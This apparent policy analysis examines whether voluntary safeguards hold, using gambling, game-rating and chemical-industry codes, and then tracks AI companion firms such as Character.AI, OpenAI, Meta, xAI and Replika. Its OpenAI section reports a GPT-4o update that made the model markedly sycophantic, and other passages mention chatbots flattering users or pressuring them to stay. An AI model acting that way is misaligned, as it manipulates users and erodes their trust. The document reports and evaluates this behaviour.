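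The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) considered that risk and still recommended a comprehensive advertising ban, with exemptions and a transition period. It called the current, partly self-regulatory system insufficient. But companies can get around laws too. *Online Gambling Ads a Monster to Regulate, But It Can Be Done* (Pempus, 2026) describes a review of how gambling companies adapted to marketing restrictions in 13 jurisdictions over 16 years. The reviewers found that companies repeatedly circumvented restrictions and moved their marketing elsewhere, and concluded that rules need to be statutory and comprehensive.

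### Safeguards inside the product

Advertising brings in customers, but a gambling company's income depends on how a few of them gamble afterwards. An MP quoted in Parallel Parliament (2025), a record of British debates, said a House of Lords committee had found that 60% of the industry's profits come from the 5% of customers who are problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. On those figures, the average customer in that 5% brings in about 28 times as much profit as the average customer in the other 95%. A safeguard that halved the profit from the 5% would cost the industry 30% of its total profit.

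Self-exclusion, in which a gambler asks a company to refuse their bets for a fixed period, is the safeguard that conflicts most directly with that income. British licences have long required each company to offer it. For years, though, the safeguard worked as described but the gambling moved to other sites, because a person who had excluded themselves from one could open an account at another within minutes.

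GAMSTOP, a national scheme that started in 2018, addressed this by excluding a person from every participating website at once. At first, sites that had not joined could still accept excluded gamblers. The Gambling Commission, the regulator, made joining a condition of every online gambling licence from the end of March 2020, and suspended two companies that had not joined in time. Registration now covers all licensed gambling sites but not unlicensed ones, some of which attract excluded gamblers by advertising that they are "not on GAMSTOP".

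Banks offer another safeguard by letting customers block gambling payments. A minister told the House of Lords in 2022 that about 90% of current accounts had this feature, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling Harm (Social and Economic Impact of the Gambling Industry Committee Report)* (2022). Many banks made customers wait at least 48 hours before lifting the block. The block can cover many gambling companies, and a bank loses far less than a casino does when a customer stops betting.

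A deposit limit, which caps how much a customer can pay into a gambling account, is easier to get around. Since October 2025, British companies have had to invite new customers to set one before their first deposit, but customers can decline, and each limit applies to only one company. Someone with a £100 weekly limit at each of four companies can deposit £400 a week. Germany instead applies a single monthly limit, normally €1,000, across all licensed gambling sites.

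The remaining safeguard is for the company to intervene when a customer's gambling looks dangerous. A company that does this alone may lose a very profitable customer to a rival that doesn't intervene. In 2022 the Betting and Gaming Council was leading a pilot with GAMSTOP to test a system for sharing information about customers at risk.

The Gambling Commission has since gone further and now requires licensed companies to check public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, when a customer's net deposits pass £150 in 30 days. It has also decided to introduce fuller financial risk assessments for the highest spenders, over objections from the horse racing industry. High spenders are two to five times more likely to show signs of debt, such as debt management plans, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission* (2026).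 That is a reason to check them, though many of them can afford what they spend.

### What changed when the law stepped in

Funding for treatment and research also moved from voluntary to compulsory. For years, licensed companies had to contribute but could choose how much, and some gave as little as £1. The 2005 Act let ministers impose a statutory levy, but none took effect until April 2025. Companies now pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, with online casinos and bookmakers at the top rate. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research.

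The unused power fits poorly with the theory that companies restrain themselves to avoid government regulation. Ministers had the power throughout, yet the threat of its use did not make small contributors pay more. Perhaps they doubted that ministers would ever act, or assumed that a larger company's donations would be enough to prevent it.

Making these measures compulsory clearly increased companies' participation. Every licensed site now honours a GAMSTOP registration, and companies can no longer decide how much to contribute to treatment. It is much harder to establish whether gambling harm fell as a result. People who exclude themselves have already decided to stop, so they would probably gamble less than others even without the scheme. Britain also replaced its main gambling survey in 2023 with one that uses a different method, so there is no simple way to compare problem gambling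 before and after these measures became compulsory.

### Loot boxes

In video games, outsiders can check a safeguard inside a digital product. A loot box is a purchase that gives the player a random reward, much like a lottery ticket. Apple requires games in its app store to disclose the odds of each reward, and age-rating bodies have introduced labels that warn buyers about loot boxes. Both are private rules not backed by law.

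In *What Are the Odds?* (2023), Xiao, Henderson and Newall examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the UK. They found loot boxes in 77 and could assess the odds disclosures in 75. Of those, only 64% disclosed any odds, compared with 95.6% in an earlier audit of games in China, where the law requires disclosure. Only one game in the UK sample displayed the odds automatically on the purchase page. The two markets differ in other ways, so the law may not account for the whole gap.

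In a later audit, Xiao found that 71% of popular games with loot boxes on Google's app store had no warning label. Adding a label requires no change to the game, so the companies could have followed the rule with little difficulty.

A law doesn't guarantee a better result. Belgium treats paid loot boxes as illegal gambling, but when Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there in 2022, 82 still made money from random rewards. The Belgian regulator had done little to enforce the ban. Legal force alone therefore can't explain China's higher compliance, and a lawmaker who copies a strict rule without paying for inspections may get the same low compliance as Belgium.

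### How to measure displacement

1. List the places where the activity could go, and start counting in all of them before the rule takes effect. For a companion app, these include voice calls, storytelling games, general assistants and apps whose makers haven't signed the code.

2. Count something that people experience. Minutes with a logo on screen are a better measure than the number of logos, and hours of conversation are better than the number of accounts a company has blocked.

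3. Estimate what would have happened without the rule, using a group or country that it doesn't affect. Otherwise ordinary growth in the market will look like displacement.

4. Divide the unexpected rise elsewhere by the fall in the restricted area. The result is the displacement rate. For gambling advertisements within football broadcasts it was 0.34 ÷ 2.57, or about 13%.

The invented companion code from the coverage test applied to 15,000 of the 100,000 hours a week that teenagers spent in open-ended chat. Suppose that without the code all use would have grown by 10% in a year, to 16,500 covered hours and 93,500 uncovered hours. With the code, the figures a year later are 1,500 and 101,000. Covered hours are 15,000 lower than expected and uncovered hours are 7,500 higher, so the displacement rate is 50%. The companies can truthfully report a 90% fall in the chats that the code covers,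 although total hours are only 7% lower than they would have been without the code and slightly higher than before it.

5. Repeat the calculation for the heaviest users. If casual users stop and dependent ones move, the average will look reassuring while the people most at risk carry on as before.

6. When a voluntary rule becomes law, check again, and look especially at companies outside the regulator's reach. A scheme can cover every licensed company and still miss the ones that advertise their absence from it.

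## Read the record of companion companies since 2024

All three tests depend on counts from before and after a rule took effect. Outsiders rarely have these counts for AI companions because the conversations are private. They can still keep a dated record of each safeguard, from the first promise to the latest change. This record can show that a company weakened a promise or tightened its rules only under threat, though it won't measure harm.

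### What to write down

1. *What the company promised.* Copy the exact words and save the page, because the company can edit it later. Note separately the day it made the promise and the day the change took effect.

2. *What prompted it.* List the lawsuits, inquiries and news stories of the preceding months. An event that came first isn't necessarily the cause, so note whether the company gave a reason.

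3. *What changed in the product.* An announcement is good evidence of a promise and weak evidence of compliance. Tests by outsiders are better.

4. *Who could reverse it.* This might be a product manager, a new owner, a judge or a legislature.

Each entry also needs a label for its kind of evidence. A company statement gives the company's position. An internal document can show what staff permitted or knew, though a leaked extract may not be representative. The plaintiff still has to prove an allegation made in a lawsuit.

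### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI tightened its rules for teenagers in stages. In December 2024, two months after the bereaved mother's lawsuit, it announced a separate model for teenagers and a notice after an hour of use. On October 29, 2025, it said it would limit users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then lower the limit, and end these chats entirely by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, Fortune). Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The company also promised a new age-assurance system.

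The two-hour limit alone probably restricted few people; the main restriction was the end of open-ended chat. According to a Justice Department filing of October 2026, users spent an average of about two hours a day on the platform (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). If teenagers' habits were similar, a typical teenager would barely have noticed the limit.

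The restriction affected about a tenth of accounts. According to company records that Kentucky cites in a lawsuit, the company had more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. But accounts aren't the same as active users, and the true share of minors was probably higher because some children had certainly declared themselves adults. The share the company actually restricted depended on how many minors it could identify.

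In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to provide information for a study of companion chatbots and children. Commissioner Holyoak cited reports that employees might have warned their companies about inadequate protection for young users. Several families had already sued Character.AI when it made the change, and the company acknowledged that regulators' questions were part of its reason. It also said it wanted to set a precedent for teenage safety. Both motives may have been real, and we can't tell from the record how much each one mattered.

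Reactions at the time were mostly favourable, with reservations. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan it was a "good first step". She also asked how the company would verify ages and what would happen to teenagers who suddenly lost a companion they depended on. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported similar doubts about age verification.

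The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint*, filed in January 2026 against the company and its founders, began the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). That October, in a court filing, officials from dozens of states identified two gaps in the under-18 restriction. It applies only to users the company correctly identifies as minors, and it doesn't cover Stories, a feature for interactive fiction with the characters. These are allegations, but the first gap exists in any system that depends on age assurance. The second could let teenagers shift their time to Stories, and measuring that shift would require data on the hours they spent there before and after November 2025.

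Character.AI added other safeguards in 2026. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) describes new measures to direct people who mention suicide or self-harm to support, monitor conversations more closely and let users block one another.

The entry for the under-18 limit, as it stood in early December 2026, looks like this.

| Question | Entry | Kind of evidence |
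|---|---|---|
| What did the company promise? | No open-ended chat for under-18s from November 25, 2025 | Company statement |
| What prompted it? | Families' lawsuits, a federal inquiry and questions from regulators | Court and agency records; the company confirms the last in part |
| What changed? | Users identified as minors lost open-ended chat but kept Stories | Company statement; state officials' filing |
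| Who could reverse it? | Management, or a new owner, unless a law or court order prevents it | State officials' filing |

### The restriction changes hands

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the court that the under-18 limit "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Their full filing, a Notice of Interest and Reservation of Rights, is on the New York attorney general's website. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) links to it and to the other main court papers.

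The officials had sought firmer terms from the company before the bankruptcy but "could not reach agreement". They now asked that any buyer restrict minors' open-ended chat, maintain crisis safeguards, and check ages by some means besides a self-declared birthdate. The draft contract Character.AI offered to bidders contained none of the states' nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

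On November 14 the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as its opening bidder, at $10 million in cash plus certain liabilities. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the identity of the bidder's financial backer confidential. The backer was still publicly identified as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, and the judge then approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder.

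Smirks and Pangs won the December 1 auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of Character.ai's technology for $20 million. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

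As of December 5, 2026, the court had not approved the sale. It had approved the bidding rules, as the company reported in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and then the lead bidder. The sale hearing is on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete the deal around December 31.

The company says the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or data. This answers part of the objection the states raised in November, that the buyer could use or resell users' chats, including children's, without restriction. But it does not stop a 15-year-old from opening a new account, and it does not exclude minors whom Character.AI had recorded as adults. The states think there are many such minors.

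The company also described the buyer as committed to its safety standards, but it mentioned no contract term requiring the buyer to keep the under-18 limit. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the agreement Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16, even the promises about users' privacy ended when the sale closed.

The limit could still become binding if the judge makes it a condition of the sale, or if the states are right that the platform can't lawfully be sold without the safeguards their consumer protection and companion chatbot laws require. If the states are right, some of what Character.AI did voluntarily is already compulsory in those states, regardless of the contract's terms.

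### Did the restriction bankrupt the company?

Character.AI went bankrupt within a year of ending open-ended chat for teenagers. Its losses began long before the restriction, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence that restraint ruins a companion business, though a rival might draw that conclusion.

The table compares the company's computing spending with its highest monthly revenue, $5.3 million. It uses court figures that Bot Mutiny repeats from Koebler's reporting.

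| Period | Computing per month | Shortfall at record revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $8.5 million |
| 2025 | $10.0 million | $4.7 million |
| January–August 2026 | $7.0 million | $1.7 million |

The last row is $56.1 million divided by eight months. Salaries and benefits came to another $2.5 million a month in 2026. The restriction took effect with five weeks of 2025 left, so it can't explain the first row and can explain very little of the second. After it took effect, the gap between computing costs and record revenue narrowed, mainly because the company switched to cheaper hardware and to models that other developers had released.

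A rough upper estimate supports the same conclusion. If teenagers had brought in 10% of record revenue, in line with their share of accounts, losing all of it would have cost the company about $0.5 million a month. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Even if teenagers had brought in three times that share, the restriction would account for less than a fifth of the loss, and it would also have saved the cost of computing their conversations.

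PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts mobile revenue from companion apps at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure for the same quarter of 2023, so weak demand for companions in general was not the problem either.

The restriction may have hurt the company in ways that these figures don't capture. The former chief executive cited more than 20 million monthly users, while the Justice Department filing lists 12 million. If both are right, the platform lost about 8 million. Minors who gave their real birthdates would have made up roughly 2 million of the original 20 million, so their departure could explain a quarter of the decline. Teenagers who gave false birthdates, and adults who left because their friends had gone or because the cheaper models were worse, may explain some of the rest. A shrinking audience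 also makes it harder to raise money from investors.

Legal costs contributed too. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. The legal costs also arose from harms that families said had occurred before the restriction, so they resulted more from acting late than from the safeguard.

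It is more surprising that Character.AI kept the restriction while it ran out of money. In the game between Wren and Finch, a company that may not survive has little reason to protect its reputation. But a large enough expected penalty can deter even such a company. Character.AI was facing dozens of attorneys general, and reopening teenagers' chats would have invited more lawsuits just as it was looking for a buyer.

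The buyer, by contrast, has no record of its own to protect. Its cash payment equals about three months of Character.AI's losses at the August rate, so it will presumably need to cut costs or raise revenue quickly.

### OpenAI: a quick reversal and a slower argument

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, markedly more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In May, the company said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in A/B tests, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

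The safeguard eroded without anyone deciding to weaken it, and OpenAI repaired it quickly. It also said it would treat similar problems as grounds for stopping future releases. Only people inside the company could say whether it keeps that promise the next time the test results and the testers disagree.

Pressure for growth continued. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had told staff that autumn about severe competitive pressure and said that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users. One goal was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is a journalists' account of internal messages, so it is better evidence of what managers wanted than of what engineers then did to the model.

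Meanwhile OpenAI strengthened its protections for teenagers. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. It introduced parental controls the following month and in January 2026 began using behaviour to estimate which users were under 18.

OpenAI planned to loosen its rules for adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations from that December. The company missed that date, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. Looser rules for adults are compatible with stricter rules for minors, since better age assurance would let a company relax its rules for adults. But any error in estimating age would then matter more.

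OpenAI restored GPT-4o in 2025 for the users who missed it, then removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Protests from attached customers had delayed the change by about six months.

### Meta: what the internal rules allowed

The most revealing entry for Meta is its internal chatbot guidelines, which permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters published extracts in August 2025. Nolan reports that a Meta spokesperson told Fortune the examples were inaccurate and that the company had removed them. Both the extracts and the reply belong in the record, labeled as such. The extracts show that the written rules permitted these conversations, but not how often a chatbot had them.

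Meta then tightened its rules in steps. Within weeks it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, along with conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents block AI characters and see summaries of the topics their children discussed. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready.

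The internal document shows that some of Meta's early steps withdrew a permission that parents hadn't known about. With only Meta's public statements, a reader would see a company adding one protection after another. So a record should include what a product allowed before the first promise, if anyone can find out.

### xAI: few promises to break

Elon Musk's company xAI added companions to its Grok app in July 2025. The best known, Ani, was an anime character who became more sexual as the user's "affection" score rose. Campaigners soon complained that children could access her.

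xAI adds little evidence about whether promises last, since it had promised so little. It matters more as a competitor, because it gives some users somewhere to go when other companies restrict romantic or sexual chat.

xAI did tighten one rule in January 2026, after Grok users had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. It restricted the editing of such images, and 35 attorneys general asked for further action, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. The rule covered images, so it isn't evidence that xAI changed its companions.

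### Replika: users who wanted the old version back

Replika's record starts earlier, in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered its maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children. Replika removed erotic roleplay for all users the same month. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Many users were distraught and said their companions had changed beyond recognition. In late March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February 1.

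Here customers got the company to partly reverse a safeguard within about two months, though newer users did not get the feature back. This is the clearest of these cases of users' attachment working against a restriction. The users also had a reasonable complaint, since they were adults who had paid for a certain kind of relationship and the company had changed it without warning. A better age check might have protected children without taking anything from these adults, but the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and found its age checks still inadequate.

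Replika also received a letter that 42 attorneys general sent in December 2025. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, the letter went to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's parent. The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings by January 16, 2026. Anyone keeping a record can ask each company what it had promised by that date and check those promises a year later.

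### How much weight five companies can bear

| Company | Tightened | Loosened, or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for identified minors, November 2025 | Kept Stories open to minors |
| OpenAI | Added parental controls, September 2025, and age estimates, January 2026 | Released a sycophantic update, April 2025, and reversed it within days |
| Meta | Announced a suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters, January 2026 | Had allowed romantic chat with children in its internal rules until August 2025 |
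| xAI | Restricted sexualised images of real people, January 2026 | Launched a sexualised companion, July 2025 |
| Replika | Removed erotic roleplay, February 2023 | Restored it for existing users, March 2023 |

Only the Character.AI record runs to December 2026. The last product changes listed for the other four date from March 2026 or earlier, so readers should check for later changes before relying on those records.

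Most of the tightening concerned minors and followed a lawsuit, an official order or an embarrassing news story. This fits the theory that companies restrain themselves when a law or penalty looks likely, but it would also fit if companies learned of problems from the news and wanted to fix them. We can't tell which explanation is right, or how much of the change would have happened anyway, without comparing these companies with similar ones that faced no pressure.

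These five are also unusual because reporters and attorneys general watch them closely, which makes them more likely to tighten their rules and more likely to be caught if they don't. A small app can drop its break reminder, or make its chatbot slightly more flattering, without anyone writing about it. The table includes only one change in flattery, and it was so obvious that users complained within days.

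Five cases would be too few to estimate a rate even if the companies had been chosen at random. If none of five randomly chosen companies had withdrawn a safeguard within a year, the true yearly rate of withdrawal could still plausibly be as high as 45%, because at that rate a sample of five would include no withdrawals about 5% of the time.

A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. Character.AI's restriction contradicts the claims that a companion company will never turn away a large group of its users and that a failing company always drops its costly safeguards first. Replika's case shows that a safeguard is not necessarily secure once it is in the software.

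If the court approves the sale, Character.AI will provide a better test than any of these, because the same product and most of the same users will pass to a new owner on a known date. Researchers could open test accounts before December 31, some with a declared age of 15 and others with an adult birthdate but messages typical of a teenager, and record what each can access, including Stories. Repeating the checks every month would reveal any change the buyer made to the limit, announced or not.

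## Predict which companion safeguards will hold

The food, alcohol and gambling codes mostly show how voluntary rules fall short, so a checklist based only on them would predict that every companion safeguard will fail. But some voluntary rules in other industries have worked, at least in part, and the reasons they worked help identify which promises companion companies will probably keep.

### Undercover shoppers and game ratings

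The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), a US industry body, gives video games age ratings. An M rating means a game may suit people aged 17 and over. No federal law stops a shop from selling an M-rated game to a 14-year-old, so the rating restricts sales only if shops choose to enforce it.

In 2000 the FTC began sending 13- to 16-year-olds into shops without a parent to try to buy M-rated games. That year 85% of them succeeded. The share fell to 42% by 2005 and 13% by 2010. The Supreme Court then struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, making similar laws much less likely. When the FTC repeated the test in 2012, the share was still 13%, so shops apparently kept enforcing the ratings after the main legal threat had faded.

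Publicity seems to have mattered. The first results left retailers "unpleasantly surprised", according to the Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey*. The FTC then published results for each chain, so parents could see in FTC (2009) that Toys "R" Us had sold M-rated games to 44% of the young shoppers, while GameStop and Target had refused about nine in ten. The ESRB also sends mystery shoppers twice a year to audit the shops of retailers on its council, according to its *FTC: ESRB Has Most Effective Ratings Enforcement*. Most of the improvement came before a bill in Congress to fine shops $5,000, which Kotaku's *FTC: It's Increasingly Difficult for Children to Buy M-Rated Games* reported in 2008.

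The rule was also easy to keep, because asking for identification costs a shop one sale at most, and anyone can tell whether the shop sold the game. But a company that enforces one rule well may neglect another. In 2012, Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who tried to buy one.

These tests measured sales, not how many children played the games. If every shop had a 13% chance of making the sale, a teenager who tried five shops would have about a 50% chance of getting the game. An older brother could also buy it for them.

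### A regulator in the background

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", helped the institute. Twice the institute gave the Commission its assessment of a plant, and the Commission then made its own inspections and once ordered a shutdown.

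There were also few nuclear operators, and regulation limited the competition between them. Many companion companies compete for the same users, so a similar institute would have a harder job even with an equally strong regulator behind it.

### Responsible Care before and after audits

The American chemical industry had a much weaker arrangement. Its trade association launched a code called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

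King and Lenox tested the code using pollution reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Members polluted more than comparable companies when the code began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. Some analyses found that members improved more slowly, but that result disappeared when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the study is stronger evidence that the code failed to help than that it did harm. Toxic emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that the code had not caused.

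The same code seems to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different statistical method gave only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which was still worth $180 million a year in avoided losses. Members probably followed the code more closely on accidents than on pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the cost of pollution falls on the neighbours.

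From 2005 the association required outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. Perhaps this was because the original code required companies to have certain procedures without setting how much pollution they had to cut, so auditors could certify a procedure that achieved nothing.

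These results complicate some of King's own advice. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he lists outside pressure, impartial evaluation and third-party checks as features of effective programmes, and says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The later studies give little support to that claim, at least for emissions and accidents.

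A code can also benefit companies without doing much for the public. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that after the chemical industry formed a self-regulatory institution, an accident at one company did less harm to the others. The industry had protected its shared reputation. Companion companies also share a reputation, and a badge that reassured parents could protect it without making any chatbot safer.

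### When companies follow through

Threatening companies can get them to promise safeguards, but it may be a poor way to get them to keep those promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial plants subject to the US Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record were less likely to follow through. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, Short adds that activists can do some of the monitoring.

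Companies that volunteer without a threat may have been more willing from the start, so the study doesn't show that threats backfire. It is still a reason to be careful with promises made in a crisis. Character.AI announced its restriction on minors the day after two senators announced a bill to ban such chatbots for young users, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025). This evidence suggests that the company's new owner would be more likely to keep the restriction if someone tested it every month than if officials sent another warning letter.

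In 2010 the public health researchers Sharma, Teret and Brownell proposed standards for food companies that regulate themselves. One was that companies should base their rules on science and on the findings of major scientific bodies, according to *The role and challenges of the food industry in addressing chronic disease*, an article that gives PepsiCo's view. PepsiCo agreed, but a company can easily accept this standard because it sets no consequences for breaking the rules. *Benchmarking Food and Beverage Companies on Obesity Prevention and Nutrition Policies*, an Australian evaluation, suggests that governments strengthen voluntary commitments with reporting rules, measurable targets with deadlines, and sanctions.

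Brownell soon lost faith in cooperation altogether, calling it "a trap" in *Thinking Forward* (2012) and arguing that governments and public health groups should work for regulation instead.

### Six questions to ask

1. *Is the safeguard cheap to keep?* Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that a company which builds safer, less addictive companions loses users to rivals. That is true of some safeguards, but chemical companies reduced accidents because accidents were expensive, and a companion company may likewise save money by keeping a suicidal user safe and itself out of court.

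2. *Does it cover the real exposure?* Count the hours of conversation on products outside the rule, and watch for exemptions as lawmakers and companies write it. Technology companies have been trying to shape state chatbot laws so that they exempt some key products, according to McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*.

3. *Are its thresholds and complaints judged independently?* King and Lenox suggest giving enforcement to "informed outsiders". A judge who depends on the industry may be biased, and one who can't see the company's data may be unable to reach a verdict. JCOTS recommends transparency rules partly to make independent public oversight possible.

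4. *Can the activity move elsewhere?* It could move to another feature of the same app, another company, or an account with a false age.

5. *Can outsiders see a breach quickly?* This depends on how many tests they need. If a crisis referral fails in 5% of conversations, 60 test conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Suppose instead that a chatbot begins to endorse users' bad decisions 55% of the time, up from 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, testers would need about 1,600 conversations before it and another 1,600 after it.

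6. *Is there a credible penalty?* It could come from a regulator, a court or a gatekeeper, meaning a company that controls access to customers, such as an app store.

The questions predict different things, so counting the favourable answers would be misleading. Cost, visibility and penalties help predict whether a company will keep its promise, while coverage and displacement help predict whether keeping it will protect anyone. Independent judging matters mostly when the rule is vague, such as one against "excessive" flattery. Game ratings lasted without legal penalties because they were cheap and breaches were easy to see, but a costly safeguard whose breaches are hard to see probably needs both inspections and penalties.

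### App stores as gatekeepers

Most phone apps reach users through Apple's or Google's store. Either company can refuse or remove an app, even a small companion app that no attorney general has heard of. In some ways the app stores resemble the game retailers, since they can turn away one product and still sell thousands of others, and two app stores should be easier to monitor than thousands of shops. Large retailers also enforced the game ratings better than small ones. In the FTC's 2005 test, national chains sold M-rated games to 35% of the young shoppers, while regional or local sellers sold them to 63%.

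The evidence so far that app stores would enforce a companion rule is weak. The loot-box audits found many games on Apple's store that didn't disclose the required odds and many on Google's without the warning label. Users can also open many chatbots in a web browser, which a store doesn't control. Google also makes its own chatbot, so it would have to enforce the rule against itself as well as its rivals.

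The retailers improved after someone tested them and published the results by name, and researchers could do the same for app stores. They could set up phones for a fictional 14-year-old, try to download the 50 most popular companion apps from each store, and report how many each store allowed and how many of those offered sexual roleplay. Running the test twice a year would show whether the stores were improving.

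### Apply the questions to six safeguards

In this table, "yes" is always the answer that favours the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Cheap to keep? | Covers the exposure? | Judged independently? | Hard to avoid by moving? | Breach easy to see? | Credible penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referrals | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Yes in short chats | Yes |
| Break reminders | Depends how the company earns money | Partly | No | No | Yes | In some states |
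| Sexual-content limits for minors | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Age assurance | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Growing |
| Limits on minors' open-ended chat | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | For large companies |
| Limits on sycophancy and emotional pressure | Mostly no | Partly | No | No | No | Weak, but growing |

The forecasts below are inferences from these answers, and no study has tested them. Each percentage is a judgement of the chance that a company promising the safeguard in December 2026 will meet the condition at the end of 2027. The forecasts account for laws that states have already passed.

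| Safeguard | In force and obeyed | Also still reducing harm | What would prove the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referrals | 85% | 60% | More than three in ten companies give no helpline after an explicit suicidal message |
| Break reminders | 75% | 25% | Randomised tests at most companies show reminders still cutting long sessions by a tenth after six months |
| Sexual-content limits for minors | 75% | 50% | Accounts with a declared age of 15 get sexual roleplay from most companies that forbid it |
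| Age assurance | 85% | 30% | Most companies restrict test accounts that have adult birthdates but write like 14-year-olds |
| Limits on minors' open-ended chat | 65% | 30% | Teenagers' total hours in such chats, on all apps, fall by a quarter compared with the existing trend |
| Limits on sycophancy and emotional pressure | 25% | 15% | Quarterly tests find no increase in flattery or pressure to stay at most companies |

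*Crisis referrals* are the most likely to hold. They interrupt few conversations, and a company that removed them would look terrible in court. By May 2026, families and others had brought more than 25 lawsuits over chatbots and mental health (Engle, Atleson and Evans, 2026, *AI Companion Tech Governance*). Crisis referrals are weakest in long conversations. ChatGPT failed the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test only after more than an hour of chat, so a tester who sends one worrying sentence to a new account would miss that kind of failure.

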